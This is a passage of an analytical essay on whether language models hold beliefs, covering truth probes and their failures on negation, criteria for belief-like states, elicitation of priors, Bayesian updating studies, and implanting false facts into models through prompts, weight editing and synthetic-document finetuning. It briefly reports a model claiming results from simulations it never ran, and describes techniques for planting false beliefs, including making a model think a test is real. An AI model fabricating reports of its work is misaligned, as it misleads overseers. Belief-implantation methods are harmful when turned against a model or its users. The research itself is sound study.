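Research on Othello-GPT, a model trained on lists of Othello moves, shows how much a probe's results depend on the categories researchers train it to detect. Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes worked well if they classified each occupied square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. That classification and whose turn it is together determine the colour of the piece. The model seems to have encoded the board from the point of view of the player to move, while the colours were the researchers' own way of describing it.

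In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell tested whether a language model's activations could be used to tell true statements from false ones. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, and trained small neural networks, called probes, on the activations of a model with 6.7 billion parameters. To check that a probe had not just learned about one subject, they trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, where it did well. When Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the method on LLaMA 30B, a larger model, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97% depending on the subject and layer.

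But the statements contained almost no negations. Levinstein and Herrmann negated some of the scientific facts, on which their probes had scored 81–83%, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A person who knows the first sentence is true would recognize the second as false, but the probes' accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the original statements, including the facts in their positive form, and on 550 negated statements about companies. These probes scored only 53–60% on the negated facts.

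Burns and colleagues had a method that needed no labels. They gave the probe pairs of opposite sentences, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained it to give the two sentences probabilities that added up to 1. If p⁺ is the output for the positive sentence and p⁻ the output for its negation, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The second term of the loss keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for every sentence, but it also pushes outputs toward 0 and 1. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. At best, then, this probe shows which sentence the model treats as true, not how confident the model is.

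Burns and colleagues' probes often reached accuracies above 80%. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, which used simple facts and their negations, the probes scored between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for sentences without a negation and 0.035 for sentences with one. The probes had mostly learned to detect the word "not", even though the researchers had adjusted the activations to hide it. Detecting "not" is a nearly perfect solution to the training problem, but it doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true.

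More sentence pairs would not solve the underlying problem, because a probe could be perfectly consistent without tracking truth. It could instead track whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed". Every sentence is either that or "false or not commonly believed", so the two probabilities add up to 1, just as they do for "true" and "false".

### What later probes repaired

An early layer may record only whether the city and the country belong together and whether the sentence contains "not", which would explain the failure on negated sentences.

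| Sentence | Belong together | Contains "not" | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Australia | No | Yes | Yes |

For sentences without "not", belonging together is the same as being true, so a probe trained only on those sentences will get the two sentences with "not" backwards. No linear probe can classify all four correctly using only whether the places belong together (m = 1 if they do, −1 if they don't) and whether the sentence contains "not" (n = −1 if it does, 1 if it doesn't). A linear probe computes am + bn, which is a + b for one true sentence and −(a + b) for the other, and these can't both be positive. If a linear probe classifies all four correctly at some later layer, the model must have combined the two facts by then. This gives researchers a reason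 to prefer linear probes, since a more complex probe could combine the facts itself.

Bürger and colleagues found evidence of both kinds of information. They described one direction that separates true from false sentences, negated or not, and another that reverses for negated sentences. Their classifier used both directions to distinguish truths from lies with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

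Poulis and colleagues then trained probes at every layer of a similar model. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is exactly backwards. A probe trained on positive sentences about cities was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, it scored about 0 at layers 4 to 10 and then did well in the middle layers. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction accounted for more after that. Bürger and colleagues had apparently taken their measurements at a layer where the model had only partly computed whether the sentence was true.

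Marks and Tegmark (2024), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went further by testing whether the model used what the probes found. They asked a model whether a statement was true or false and shifted its activations along the truth direction while it processed the statement. The shift could make the model treat a false statement as true, or the reverse. In a comment on the blog post *How well do truth probes generalise*, one of the two researchers reported that probes carried over to new kinds of sentences better in larger models, based on a comparison of LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

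Probes still fail in some cases. Poulis and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on the same task with only two cities scored 0.57 on these lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did poorly on sums with two or three. Adding the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees. All four models were small, with at most about 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

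These limits matter for agents because an agent may have to infer that a backup failed from a full disk, an old timestamp and a missing log entry, which has more in common with the counting task than with recalling where Paris is. A linear probe can also miss information in a long piece of reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS while the models were still reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, but probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded. If a simple probe detects no belief, the researcher may just have looked at the wrong token.

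### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) responded to the early failures by proposing four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

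Accuracy requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should know. If a model has beliefs, their truth should help explain why it performs so well. Davidson similarly argued that someone interpreting a stranger's language has to start by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, since a model trained on text full of lies could have beliefs that are reasonable but false. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test.

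Coherence requires a model's beliefs to be logically consistent and its degrees of belief to follow the laws of probability. The belief a researcher reads from the model must also stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. If the cup is to the right of the dog, then the dog is to the left of the cup, and a model that represents only one of these as true doesn't have a clear belief about where the cup is. The method must also work for combined sentences, so a researcher who can read the model's belief about Paris and its belief about Proust should be able to read its belief in a sentence about both.

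Uniformity means that one way of decoding the state works across subjects. If a high value meant "true" for cities but "false" for numbers, a researcher could decode the state only in subjects where she already knew the answers, and the point of measuring beliefs is to read them where she doesn't. Uniformity is more a requirement of usefulness than part of the ordinary idea of belief, and Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it could become easier to meet as methods improve. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject could have beliefs without having one belief-like state that covers every subject.

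The use requirement is that the state helps determine what the model writes, as a belief would. Otherwise, a probe may be detecting information that the model doesn't use. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), researchers gave a model sequences generated by a process with hidden states. They could decode the probability of each hidden state from activations in the first few layers, but replacing those activations, even all of them, did not have the expected effect on the model's predictions.

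Testing whether a model uses an internal state is harder for beliefs than for grammar. With grammar, researchers know in advance how an edit should change the next word, but the effect a changed belief should have depends on the model's goals. A model trying to inform the user and one trying to deceive him would both benefit from knowing whether the backup finished, but they would write different things. Changing a model's answer to "True or false?" is therefore only a first step. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) provides a more varied test, in which shifting a model's internal state about whether its own earlier answer was correct changed whether it took the answer back.

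### How well do models meet the criteria?

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to, and on individual attention heads, which move information from one token to another.

| Criterion | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for true and false statements | Strong in large models |
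| Use | Shifting activations along the probe's direction | Reliable changes in later behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes, and probes tested across datasets | Moderate across models |
| Uniformity | Training probes on diverse data | Truth directions consistent across subjects |

The results were especially good for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that some standard theories, including a minimal form of functionalism, allow for models to have attitudes such as belief.

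The result on use matters most to a representationalist because it rules out the possibility that the probes found only information the models did not use. The result on uniformity fits earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who found that probes trained on one task performed poorly on others but improved when trained on more than 40 datasets. Variety helps because a shortcut that works for cities, such as checking whether two names belong together, is unlikely to also work for arithmetic and film reviews.

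*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) also found only moderate coherence. It used truth probes to investigate what models believe about their own sentience, and checked the probes against the same four criteria. Accuracy and use seemed satisfied, and uniformity had some support. Part of the evidence for use was that the probes' readings stayed stable when the researchers told models to answer deceptively. This shows that the probes were not just detecting the answer the model was about to give. It is weaker evidence that the models used the internal state the probes detected, since only changing that state could show this directly.

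Poulis and colleagues' experiments suggest some reasons why coherence is harder to achieve than accuracy. A probe at the wrong layer classifies a sentence and its negation inconsistently. A probe trained on plain sentences may stop working when a question comes before them. More complicated sentences take more steps to process, and Marks and Tegmark found that probes for them work better at later layers. A probe at one layer may therefore classify "Paris is in France" correctly when the model hasn't yet finished processing "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany" at that layer.

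In all these cases, the probe may be at fault. Suppose it gives 0.9 to "The backup finished" and 0.4 to "The backup did not finish". The model may represent both as fairly likely, or its view may be consistent and the probe may be measuring it badly. The model's behaviour can help to show which. If it also accepts bets on both outcomes that guarantee a loss, the inconsistency is probably in the model. Models do make mistakes of this kind, as the work on Dutch books showed, but they may be improving. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, found that larger models gave consistent answers to related questions more often.

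A moderate score doesn't rule out beliefs, and neither does vulnerability to a Dutch book, but the score is a good reason not to rely on a single reading. An engineer who wants to know whether an agent believes the backup finished should probe several wordings of the claim, including negated ones, and distrust the result if the readings are inconsistent.

### Belief or acceptance?

A state might meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that acceptance, or treating something as settled for a particular task, could meet them too. What a person accepts affects what she does, can concern any subject, has to be fairly consistent within the task, and may be true most of the time. So a probe could find an accurate, coherent, uniform and useful state that is an acceptance.

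If an agent believes that the backup finished, an engineer can expect it to rely on the backup in its next task as well. If the agent has only accepted this to clear temporary files, it might treat whether the backup finished as an open question when someone asks it to delete the payroll records.

Friedman and Duede suggest varying the evidence and the practical stakes to tell a belief from an acceptance, since only an acceptance should change when the stakes change but the evidence doesn't. In the backup case, a researcher could give each copy of the agent either a routine note or a full log from the backup system, and tell it that its job is to delete either temporary files or payroll records. She would then read the state that represents whether the backup finished in each of the four conditions. The figures below are invented to show the two patterns.

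| Evidence | Files to delete | Reading if it is a belief | Reading if it is an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine note | Temporary files | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Routine note | Payroll records | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Full log | Temporary files | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Full log | Payroll records | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The second row is the most informative. The note is as reliable as before, so a belief should stay at 0.80, but a careful agent would no longer take the backup for granted.

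The stakes must not themselves be evidence about whether the backup worked. If the company backs up payroll records more carefully, for example, learning that the job involves them is a reason to be more confident that the backup worked. The new wording might also affect the probe's reading, since even a short question can rotate the truth direction. The researcher could check for this by applying the probe to an unrelated fact, such as "Paris is in France", in each condition. If that reading also falls when the payroll records are mentioned, the probe is responding to the wording.

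Some philosophers think beliefs themselves also vary with context. A person may know her PIN at a cash machine and be unable to recall it at her desk. On this view, a mind holds its beliefs in fragments. Friedman and Duede mention the view and doubt that probes could detect such a pattern. To distinguish a fragmented belief from an acceptance, a researcher could change the setting while keeping the evidence and the stakes the same, perhaps by moving the same request from a chat to a ticket. A fragmented belief might change with the setting, while an acceptance should change mainly with the stakes.

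Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should pay more attention to behaviour across many settings, because current probes are too coarse. Their objection is convincing against the datasets used so far. Nothing is at stake in a list of sentences about cities, so a probe trained and tested on such a list can't show whether the state would change if something were at stake. The objection is less convincing against probes in general, since a researcher can record activations while varying the stakes. Friedman and Duede describe designing the right dataset as a research task of its own.

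It would also be hard to tell from behaviour alone whether the agent's degree of belief had changed. Suppose the agent relies on the note when deleting the temporary files but runs a query before touching the payroll records. Its degree of belief may have fallen when the stakes rose, or it may have stayed at 0.80 while the agent required more certainty before deleting something valuable. The betting experiments left the same ambiguity. A probe that passed the checks above could help distinguish the two explanations.

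The experiment might also reveal two states. One could stay at 0.80 whatever the files were, while the other changed with the stakes and determined whether the agent went ahead. Such an agent would resemble Bratman's person who believes a ladder is stable but still checks it before climbing. A researcher who found only the second state might wrongly report that the agent lost its belief in the backup when someone mentioned payroll.

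## When is a learned tendency only a prior?

An agent may have no stable internal state about last night's backup and still expect backups to finish, because training left it with that tendency. *Personal Systems*, the June 2026 blog post that proposes that agents have no beliefs, would call this expectation a "prior". Whether it could also be a belief depends on what "prior" means, since people use the term for the probability of a word, a degree of belief before new evidence, and a habit of action.

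### Facts, claims, priors and grain

The post concerns software that stores a person's messages and documents and lets an agent work with them. It gives everyday words narrower meanings:

- Facts are events that the system has recorded, such as who sent a message, or what an agent did and in response to what.
- Claims are the text in the agent's context, whether or not a recorded fact supports it.
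- Priors are the model's tendencies in producing text, which come from its weights.
- Grain is the agent's tendencies in using tools: which ones it calls, what triggers the calls and when it makes none. The name comes from wood, which splits easily along its grain.
- Lessons are pairs of a context and an action, which engineers can use to retrain an agent's grain.

These terms fit the backup case fairly well. If the system logged that an earlier session wrote a note at 2 a.m., it is a fact that the session wrote it, but the note's contents are still only a claim. The agent's habit of deleting files without running the query is part of its grain.

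The post's claim that agents have no beliefs is less convincing. It defines a belief as a statement that people make about an agent, usually after watching it for a while, such as "agent D believes it should obey all instructions from humans". By that definition people have no beliefs either, since a statement about someone belongs to whoever makes it. An interpretationist would add that if the statement keeps predicting what agent D does, agent D has the belief. And in Bayes' rule a prior is a degree of belief, so an agent with priors in that sense would have something close to beliefs.

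The vocabulary also lacks a word for the conclusions an agent draws from its claims. Suppose the agent runs the query, gets an error and keeps the old files. Its conclusion that the backup failed isn't a habit of using tools, and it isn't a prior either, because the same weights would have led to the opposite conclusion if the query had succeeded. The conclusion becomes a claim if the agent writes it down, but the agent could then ignore it, or could rely on it without ever writing it down. If agents have beliefs about particular backups, we should expect them to be conclusions like this one.

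### The probability of a word

*Personal Systems* suggests finding an agent's priors by giving the agent's model an unfinished sentence, such as "messages are stored in _____", and seeing how the model completes it. This measures the probability of a word, which can change even if the probability of the proposition stays the same.

The wording of a prompt can change how likely a model is to use a particular phrase without changing how likely it is to express the same meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes a patient's condition. After one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. After a reworded prompt with the same information, the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing here, and their combined probability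 is 0.60 in both cases. Similarly, "finished" might be likely after "Last night's backup" but unlikely after "Backup status:", where people usually write "complete" or "OK".

Another reason is that people write about some things more often than others. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 backups finish, and people write one sentence each for 2% of those and for 60% of the 50 that fail. That makes 19 sentences about finished backups and 30 about failed ones. A model that had learned these sentences perfectly would complete "Last night's backup" with a word for failure 61% of the time, although only 5% of backups fail. If administrators stopped complaining online, the 61% figure would fall even if backups failed just as often.

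Word probabilities carry some information about the world. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats a sentence's probability as a combination of how likely its message is and how likely people are to word the message that way. GPT-2, an early language model, tended to assign higher probabilities to sentences about one moon than to sentences about several. But adding up the probabilities of synonyms doesn't fully separate the message from the wording. In Dixon's example, the probabilities of the phrases meaning "urgent" total 0.60, while the probability that the patient's condition is urgent might be 0.51 after calibration against cases with known answers.

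An experiment with coins shows that a model's completions can differ greatly from its stated answers. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models information about a coin. They then measured the probability of heads as the next outcome in the text and, separately, asked the models how many of the next 100 tosses would be heads. When they showed Llama-3.1-8B a record of 64 tosses, its next-word probability rose by 0.74 for each unit increase in the share of heads, but its stated estimate rose by only 0.02. When they told it the coin's rate of heads instead, the estimate changed with that rate, but the next-word probability barely did (0.01). Earlier, in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) contrasted the "revealed beliefs" in a model's completions with its stated answers.

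The gap shrank in larger models. For Qwen3.8-27B, the stated estimate followed the record almost perfectly, at 0.97. But an engineer who tested a small model with only the unfinished sentence could easily conclude that it had not used information she had just given it.

### A habit of action

A habit can make an agent look more confident than it is. When Yamin and colleagues proved that a roughly rational agent's actions must follow its beliefs, they allowed for agents that weigh the benefits of an action against the cost of departing from a default policy. Many methods of training language models impose a cost of this kind. If the agent deletes files without checking with probability q₀ by default, and v is how much better this is than checking, given what the agent believes and what is at stake, the best trade-off is

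logit q = logit q₀ + v.

Suppose v = −1, so that checking is better. An agent with no habit either way (q₀ = 0.5) deletes without checking 27% of the time, while an agent that deletes without checking by default (q₀ = 0.95) does so 87% of the time. The two agents have the same degree of belief in the backup and face the same stakes, but someone judging only by their actions would think the second was much surer of it.

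Changing the evidence helps to distinguish habit from belief. If a log gives reason to doubt that the backup finished, v falls, and both agents should check more often. If an agent deletes files just as often whatever the log contains, we can't infer from its behaviour whether it thinks the backup finished.

### Dispositional beliefs and dispositions to believe

If a learned tendency is more than a word probability or a habit, it might be a belief that the model holds in its weights. In 1994, the philosopher Robert Audi drew a useful distinction between a dispositional belief and a disposition to believe. Someone who learned at school that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066 has a dispositional, or stored, belief, which a question can bring to mind. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that one doesn't have yet. Most people have never considered whether 5,000,001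 is greater than 4,999,998. If asked, they would say yes at once, but they would be forming the belief then. Without this distinction, we would have to say that everyone has infinitely many beliefs about numbers.

A model's weights seem to hold both dispositional beliefs and mere dispositions to believe. A model's knowledge that Paris is the capital of France looks like a dispositional belief. Training adjusted the weights in response to text that stated or presupposed it, it is available in every conversation, and it can influence advice about embassies even when nobody has mentioned capitals. By contrast, the product of 4,817 and 362 probably never appeared in the model's training data, so a model that can multiply them is at most disposed to believe the answer once it has worked it out.

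A model computes its answer about Paris afresh each time instead of retrieving a stored sentence, but human memory may not consist of stored sentences either. A better test of belief is how widely the fact affects the model's other answers. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) counts a belief as structured only if the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts consistently. Suppose a model that has absorbed a fact gets each neighbouring question right with probability 0.9, and one that has only memorised a sentence does so with probability 0.5. If the answers are independent, five right answers multiply the odds that the model has absorbed the fact by (0.9 / 0.5)⁵, or about 19. Assuming independence overstates the evidence, because a model that knows a subject well may get all the neighbouring questions right and still have a poor grasp of the fact itself.

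In the backup case, the model's weights may encode the general belief that backups usually finish, and a disposition to believe that a particular backup finished after reading a note that it did. An incident report that attributes the incident to the model's "belief" that the backup finished should therefore identify what in the context turned the disposition into a belief.

### How researchers elicit priors

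The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief before evidence is to ask for it, but models sometimes decline to speculate, and the figure they give may not be the one they use. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, adapted an indirect method from psychology. To find GPT-4's prior for how long men live, they gave it the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked it to predict his lifespan. They then picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and used it in the next prompt. They repeated this for 12 rounds in each of 100 chains.

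If the model draws each answer at random from its posterior, the answers end up following its prior, wherever the chain began. The earlier backup figures show why. The prior was 0.90, and a note turned up with probability 0.98 if the backup finished and 0.30 if it didn't. Start a chain from "did not finish". The experimenter shows a note with probability 0.30, and the agent then answers "finished" with probability 0.967 if there is a note and 0.205 if there isn't. Its chance of answering "finished" is

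0.30 × 0.967 + 0.70 × 0.205 ≈ 0.43.

The next two rounds give 0.66 and 0.77, and the figure reaches 0.90 by the twelfth. It stays there because the chance of answering "finished" is 0.952 after a previous "finished" and 0.433 after a previous "did not finish". The next round therefore gives 0.90 × 0.952 + 0.10 × 0.433, which is again 0.90.

The method fails if the model always gives the most likely answer instead. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines this possibility. The agent would then answer "finished" if and only if it saw a note. The chain would settle at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.02), or about 0.94, for any prior between about 0.23 and 0.97. The experimenter would have measured how often notes turn up and learned almost nothing about the agent's prior.

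Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's priors mostly resembled people's. An exception was the length of pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans, while GPT-4's predictions were more realistic. Zhu and Griffiths also tested whether an elicited prior predicted other answers, by asking GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off. For proteins that switch a gene on, predictions based on the elicited prior correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4's judgements, compared with 0.85 for predictions based on a prior that treated every strength as equally likely. For proteins that switch a gene off, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the predictions based on the elicited prior had slightly larger errors. The test therefore gives only weak evidence that GPT-4 was using the elicited prior.

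### Do models revise their priors as Bayes' rule requires?

A figure that a model gives before seeing evidence is a prior in the sense of Bayes' rule only if it still affects the model's answer after the model sees the evidence. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) reports a test in which a model's strong prior vanished once experimental evidence was in its context. The model's answer fell to 0.51, whereas combining the prior and the evidence by Bayes' rule would have given 0.74.

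Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that models learn from examples in their context by implicit Bayesian inference, according to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026). In *Are Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea, that nobody who follows Bayes' rule can expect in advance to become more confident. Before the agent looks for the note, for example, it has a 0.912 chance of ending at 0.967 and a 0.088 chance of ending at 0.205, which average to its prior of 0.90. The models they tested violated this condition.

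More recently, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and asked it 1,084 times what its opponent might be holding. They compared its answers with a baseline that used only the cards and a posterior that also used the opponent's actions. The answers were closer to the baseline, but only by 0.014 on a measure where 0 means two sets of probabilities are identical. The model gave weak hands a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%.

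The model's estimates moved too much to fit their description of the result as belief inertia. Its updates were three to six times too large and had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the updates that the evidence justified, so the model was not holding on to a prior. It would have been more accurate if it had never updated. The same was true of the models in *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), a study of card and dice games, whose stated beliefs were on average farther from the correct posterior than those of a player who never updated. Even so, where the actions of two model families, Qwen and Mistral, responded to the state of the game, they followed the models' stated beliefs, which suggests that a belief can guide action even when it responds badly to evidence.

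Elsewhere, models give evidence too much weight and their priors too little. When models chose biochemical experiments in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), their first update seemed to overwrite most of the prior. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight nine models gave their own earlier answers to arithmetic questions after seeing outside evidence. Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1, but the models' weights were between 0.20 and 0.65. If an agent reasoned about the backup with a weight of 0.20, its prior odds would shrink from 9 to 1 to about 1.6 to 1. The note would then raise them to about 5 to 1, so the agent's confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.84 even though the note was good news.

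Some errors depend on whether the news is good or bad. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated the risk that patients would need ventilation. In 67% of cases, strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the estimate proportionally more than matched evidence of improvement did, and in 27% it moved the estimate less. A habit of caution may be affecting the stated probability. Such caution would be reasonable when deciding what to do, but it is a mistake when estimating a risk.

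Models apply Bayes' rule better when they can reason in writing first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify fictional proteins from experimental results, so that they couldn't rely on what they had learned about real ones. The prompt gave a prior and all the probabilities the models needed. Without written reasoning, their answers departed from the correct posterior after only a few experiments, but with it, recent models computed the posterior almost exactly, apart from occasional arithmetic errors. On a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. When given a tool for running code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. These results show that models can apply Bayes' rule to a prior in the prompt, but not that they have priors of their own.

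In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) tested whether models update in line with their own stated probabilities. As Filbry and colleagues describe the method, a model gives its prior for four hypotheses and the probability of the evidence under each. The researchers then combine these figures by Bayes' rule and compare the result with the model's updated answer. Chen and colleagues call the deviation from Bayes' rule the "information processing gap". Some ways of presenting the evidence led to nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to make the model use a learned rule of thumb.

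The rule of thumb often did better on later tasks than exact Bayesian updating. To see how, suppose an agent gives the earlier figures for the backup but answers 0.93 after reading the note, where Bayes' rule requires 0.967. If careless sessions write "finished" on two thirds of the nights when the backup fails, rather than the 30% the agent stated, then 0.93 is the right answer. The agent's updates would reflect something about notes that its stated probabilities left out. An engineer who asked the agent for those probabilities and treated them as its real prior would predict its behaviour badly, and would be wrong to change its answer to 0.967.

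### A four-part test

No single measurement can show that a tendency is a belief, because a belief shows itself in many ways. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel quotes Gilbert Ryle's example of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. She tells people so without hesitating and agrees when others say it. We would also expect her to skate warily. To judge whether an agent believes that this server's backups usually finish or merely tends to write that they do, an engineer can ask four questions.

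1. Does the tendency survive rewording? She should ask for the probability in several ways, including negated ones, and start a new conversation each time. Filbry and colleagues found that for almost every model and rule of probability they tested, separate conversations produced contradictory probabilities in more than half the scenarios. Within a single conversation Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in only 10%, probably because it could see its earlier answers.
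2. Does it support inferences? If backups usually finish, the company can probably recover a file that someone lost last week. The agent should draw that conclusion when a user asks about the file and nobody has mentioned how reliable the backups are.
3. Does it guide action? The agent should rely on backups more when it rates them as more reliable, in tasks that call for different tools.
4. Does it yield to evidence? If a log shows that 40 of the last 100 backups failed, the agent's expectation should fall and it should check more often. A single failure should settle what happened last night and barely affect the general expectation.

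How far a tendency should shift in response to new evidence depends on how much evidence it already rests on. Two agents might both put the chance of a successful backup at 0.90, one based on 10 nights and the other on 100. After five failures in a row, the first should lower its estimate to 9/15, or 0.60, and the second only to 90/105, or 0.86. Li and colleagues found that models often fail to account for this difference. In the nine open models they tested, 64 coin tosses had as much influence as 20 to 53 new tosses when the model saw the full record, and as 9 to 151 new tosses when it saw only a summary of the counts. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the 64 tosses had as much influence as 58 to 67 new ones in either format. The engineer should therefore test an agent with the log both line by line and as a summary before she concludes that it updates too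 little or too much.

A tendency that disappears when the prompt is reworded is probably just a probability of producing certain words. One that guides action but doesn't change with evidence looks more like a habit. But people have stubborn beliefs too, so a partial failure on evidence alone doesn't settle whether the tendency is a belief. If a tendency does well on all four questions, calling it "only a prior" leaves out most of what it does. An interpretationist would call it a belief, while a representationalist would still want to look inside the network.

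The answers also affect how to fix the problem. If an agent deletes files because it overestimates how reliable the backups are, showing it the log of failures may be enough. If it deletes them out of habit, the log won't help, and the engineer will have to retrain it or make the software run the query before every deletion.

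## Does a model believe what its prompt tells it?

The note about last night's backup reaches the agent through its context, while the expectation that backups finish comes from its weights. Researchers compare these two routes by giving models false facts. A model that recommends baking a cake at 450°F must be relying on whatever the researchers added, whereas a recommendation of 350°F, the usual temperature, could have come from ordinary training instead. Developers could also use this work to find out how a model would behave in real use, by making it believe that a test is real, but this fails if the model is only playing along.

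### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

- events after the end of the model's training data, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025;
- conceivable but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022;
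- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The researchers tried three ways to make a model believe a fact. Prompting states the fact in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. Another model wrote 20 versions of this prompt, each meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best. Direct editing changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute, such as those linking cake baking to 350°F. Synthetic document finetuning trains the model further on machine-written news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that all presuppose the fact. The researchers used 40,000 of these documents for each fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web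 pages.

Prompting and finetuning, the two main ways to give a model a new claim, require very different amounts of text. A single system prompt can immediately change what a model does, but finetuned models typically began to answer in line with an implanted fact only after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

### Belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They measured it by whether the model used the fact, whether it stood by it when challenged, and how it represented the fact internally.

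The researchers tested use, or "generality", with tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For the cake fact, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe the safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how oven temperature affects an oven's lifespan. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers. Prompting and finetuning both did well, except on egregious facts. Direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

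Researchers tested whether models would keep a false fact under pressure. They told the model that its recent training contained a falsehood and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models finetuned on it mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Finetuned models gave up egregiously false facts more easily. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

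Extra reasoning made little difference. The researchers finetuned Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. Its reasoning switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of cases. In one transcript, the reasoning described 350°F as the common advice but still arrived at 450°F.

Truth probes tested how the model represented the facts internally. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted fact as true and the real one as false, after either prompting or finetuning. In a harder test, probes were also trained on implanted facts. This test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted, plus 20 unaltered topics. Each probe was trained on 59 of the 60 topics and tested on the last. These probes identified most of the false facts, but they missed every finetuned one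 about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events.

A probe that can pick out an implanted falsehood doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, and one of the probes responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. A probe's failure to pick out the falsehood is therefore more informative. If no linear probe can separate a false fact from true ones, even when trained to do so, the model at least has no simple internal mark that sets the fact apart.

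Robustness is also an awkward measure of belief, because a stubborn model scores higher, even though most beliefs should change in response to a good argument. If a prompted model gives up a fact when challenged, it may have believed the fact weakly or never believed it, and we can't tell which from the challenge alone.

### What finetuning responds to

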